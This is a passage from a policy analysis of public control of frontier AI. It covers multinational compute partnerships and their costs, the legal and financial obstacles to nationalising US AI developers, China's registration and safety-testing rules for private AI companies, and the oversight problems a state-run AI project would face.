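The 2026 figure for training is close to the $1.4 billion that 10^27 operations would cost at H100 rental prices. These figures don't cover a developer's full annual budget, which would also include researchers' pay, experiments and failed runs. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that other forecasts are much higher, including Dario Amodei's earlier expectation of $5 billion to $10 billion for a training run by 2026.

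Europe's planned gigafactories show why countries would need to work together. Seven of them would cost €30 billion ($34.5 billion at $1.15 to the euro), or about $4.9 billion each. That is less than half the projected cost of the leading cluster in 2027, but the total is more than the projected cost of the leading cluster in 2028.

Computing time gives a similar result. One gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months for a training run of 10^27 operations. Seven of that size could finish in about six weeks if moving data between sites caused no delay, but Belfield cites an experiment in which spreading the training of a small model across sites made it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. At that rate, seven gigafactories would need 10 to 14 weeks, which is still practical, but only if their other users gave up the machines for that long.

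The partnership could probably train a model as large as today's leading ones. Staying at the frontier would be much harder, because the leading models keep improving and the project would need to hire experienced people. The blueprint's count of top researchers with ties to other countries is weak evidence about whether it could hire them. The count comes from Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning", and citations do not show who can build a frontier model or would move countries to do it.

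The members would also have to build better models than the open ones they can already download. The blueprint puts the gap between open and closed models at three months for some abilities and more than six for others. A partnership a year behind the best closed models would therefore produce a worse model than a free Chinese one. It might still be worth having as insurance, because members could still train their own models if governments stopped developers from releasing new open ones.

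The partnership would still depend on American chip companies. Belfield sees some leverage over the United States, since the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the chips. But he doubts that East Asian allies would use it against the country that defends them from China.

### Nationalisation

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to a few very rich people. Public ownership would let the government stop a training run or release without first winning a dispute with the owner.

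Nationalisation would also be expensive. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at $1 trillion each would cost more than a quarter of what the US government spends in a year. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a president would probably need Congress to authorise a takeover. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because no law authorised it. The Defense Production Act would not be enough, because it gives the government priority as a customer but not ownership.

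Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have suggested that the United States wait until nationalisation would be cheaper. According to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), they argued in *The Guardian* that the country should consider nationalising the two companies if they prove financially unviable in the market. They think the laboratories would remain valuable to society even if their business model failed.

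A government that bought a bankrupt developer would get its model weights and code, but perhaps not much else. Both companies rent much of their computing, and their best researchers might have left before the sale. A new public owner could face a staff revolt like OpenAI's in 2023. It could not offer shares, and under normal civil-service rules it could not pay nearly as much.

### China's private developers

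A state can do much to direct AI without owning the leading developers. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, but since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

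A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should prepare for the assessment. They need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also answer at least 95% of another set, so that a company cannot pass by making the model refuse everything. Officials can order a company to correct or suspend a service. China's rules therefore make clear who judges a public service and what happens if it fails, but the test questions mostly concern illegal or politically forbidden content. The registration rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

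A state can gain influence inside a company with a very small stake. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The US government, by contrast, got no board seat with its 9.9% stake in Intel.

For severe risks, China relies more on voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and disclose more about safety. An industry alliance linked to a government research institute organised the pledge. Like the promises made to the White House, these commitments created no new legal penalty for companies that break them.

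Companies also help the state work out which risks matter. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax alongside experts from government-linked institutes. It recommends tests for dangerous capabilities and agreed thresholds before deployment, much like the safety frameworks of American developers. It also finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

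State officials can influence which chips an AI company tries, but their direction cannot replace the engineering knowledge needed to make the chips work. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

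### What public control would improve

The best case for public control is that private companies are making decisions that could affect everyone. Voters can remove a government, and a government can share the gains from AI more widely than shareholders would. This argument is stronger for an open project than for a secret one. Belfield points out that the Manhattan Project hid its funding from Congress and most of the Cabinet. Voters could hardly have held anyone accountable for it.

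Public control should also make models harder to steal. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees from stealing its model weights, let alone a foreign intelligence service. A government can vet staff and put them in secure buildings. But the strictest rules might require American citizenship, ban personal phones and limit foreign travel. Since most top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, such rules could drive away many of the people the project most needs.

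A single American project would remove the pressure on American developers to race one another, but it might increase competitive pressure from China. Belfield expects a purely national project to alarm other countries more than a private one, because they would fear that the government planned to use it against them. Including allies might reassure them a little, since a secret attack is harder to plan when several governments are involved.

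The project could be slow, since large public projects often run years late and far over budget, as the F-35 did. Slowness would matter less if everyone else had also slowed down. If they had not, the government would own an expensive model worse than those its private competitors sold.

Concentrated power is a more serious objection. Merging every American developer into one project would leave nobody to try a different approach or discover the project's mistakes. It would also leave no supplier able to refuse the government. Anthropic could keep its ban on mass surveillance because the Pentagon did not own the company. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the demand for central control returns with every major technological revolution. That history is a reason for scepticism, but it does not show whether frontier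 AI is more dangerous than the earlier technologies.

A state that owned an AI developer would have to regulate itself. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Congress then split it up, largely because critics thought the two jobs conflicted. Even after the split, the Energy Department oversaw its own weapons plants. In 1989 FBI agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to investigate environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it under the department's supervision later pleaded guilty.

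A state-run AI project would need inspectors who answered to someone other than its managers. If the Commerce Department ran the project, for example, CAISI would have to move out of the department, because its staff could not easily fail a model that their secretary wanted to release. Belfield suggests oversight by Congress and the courts, and an international agency to monitor the project. Congress could also give the inspectors the legal power to halt training and a budget that the project's managers could not cut.
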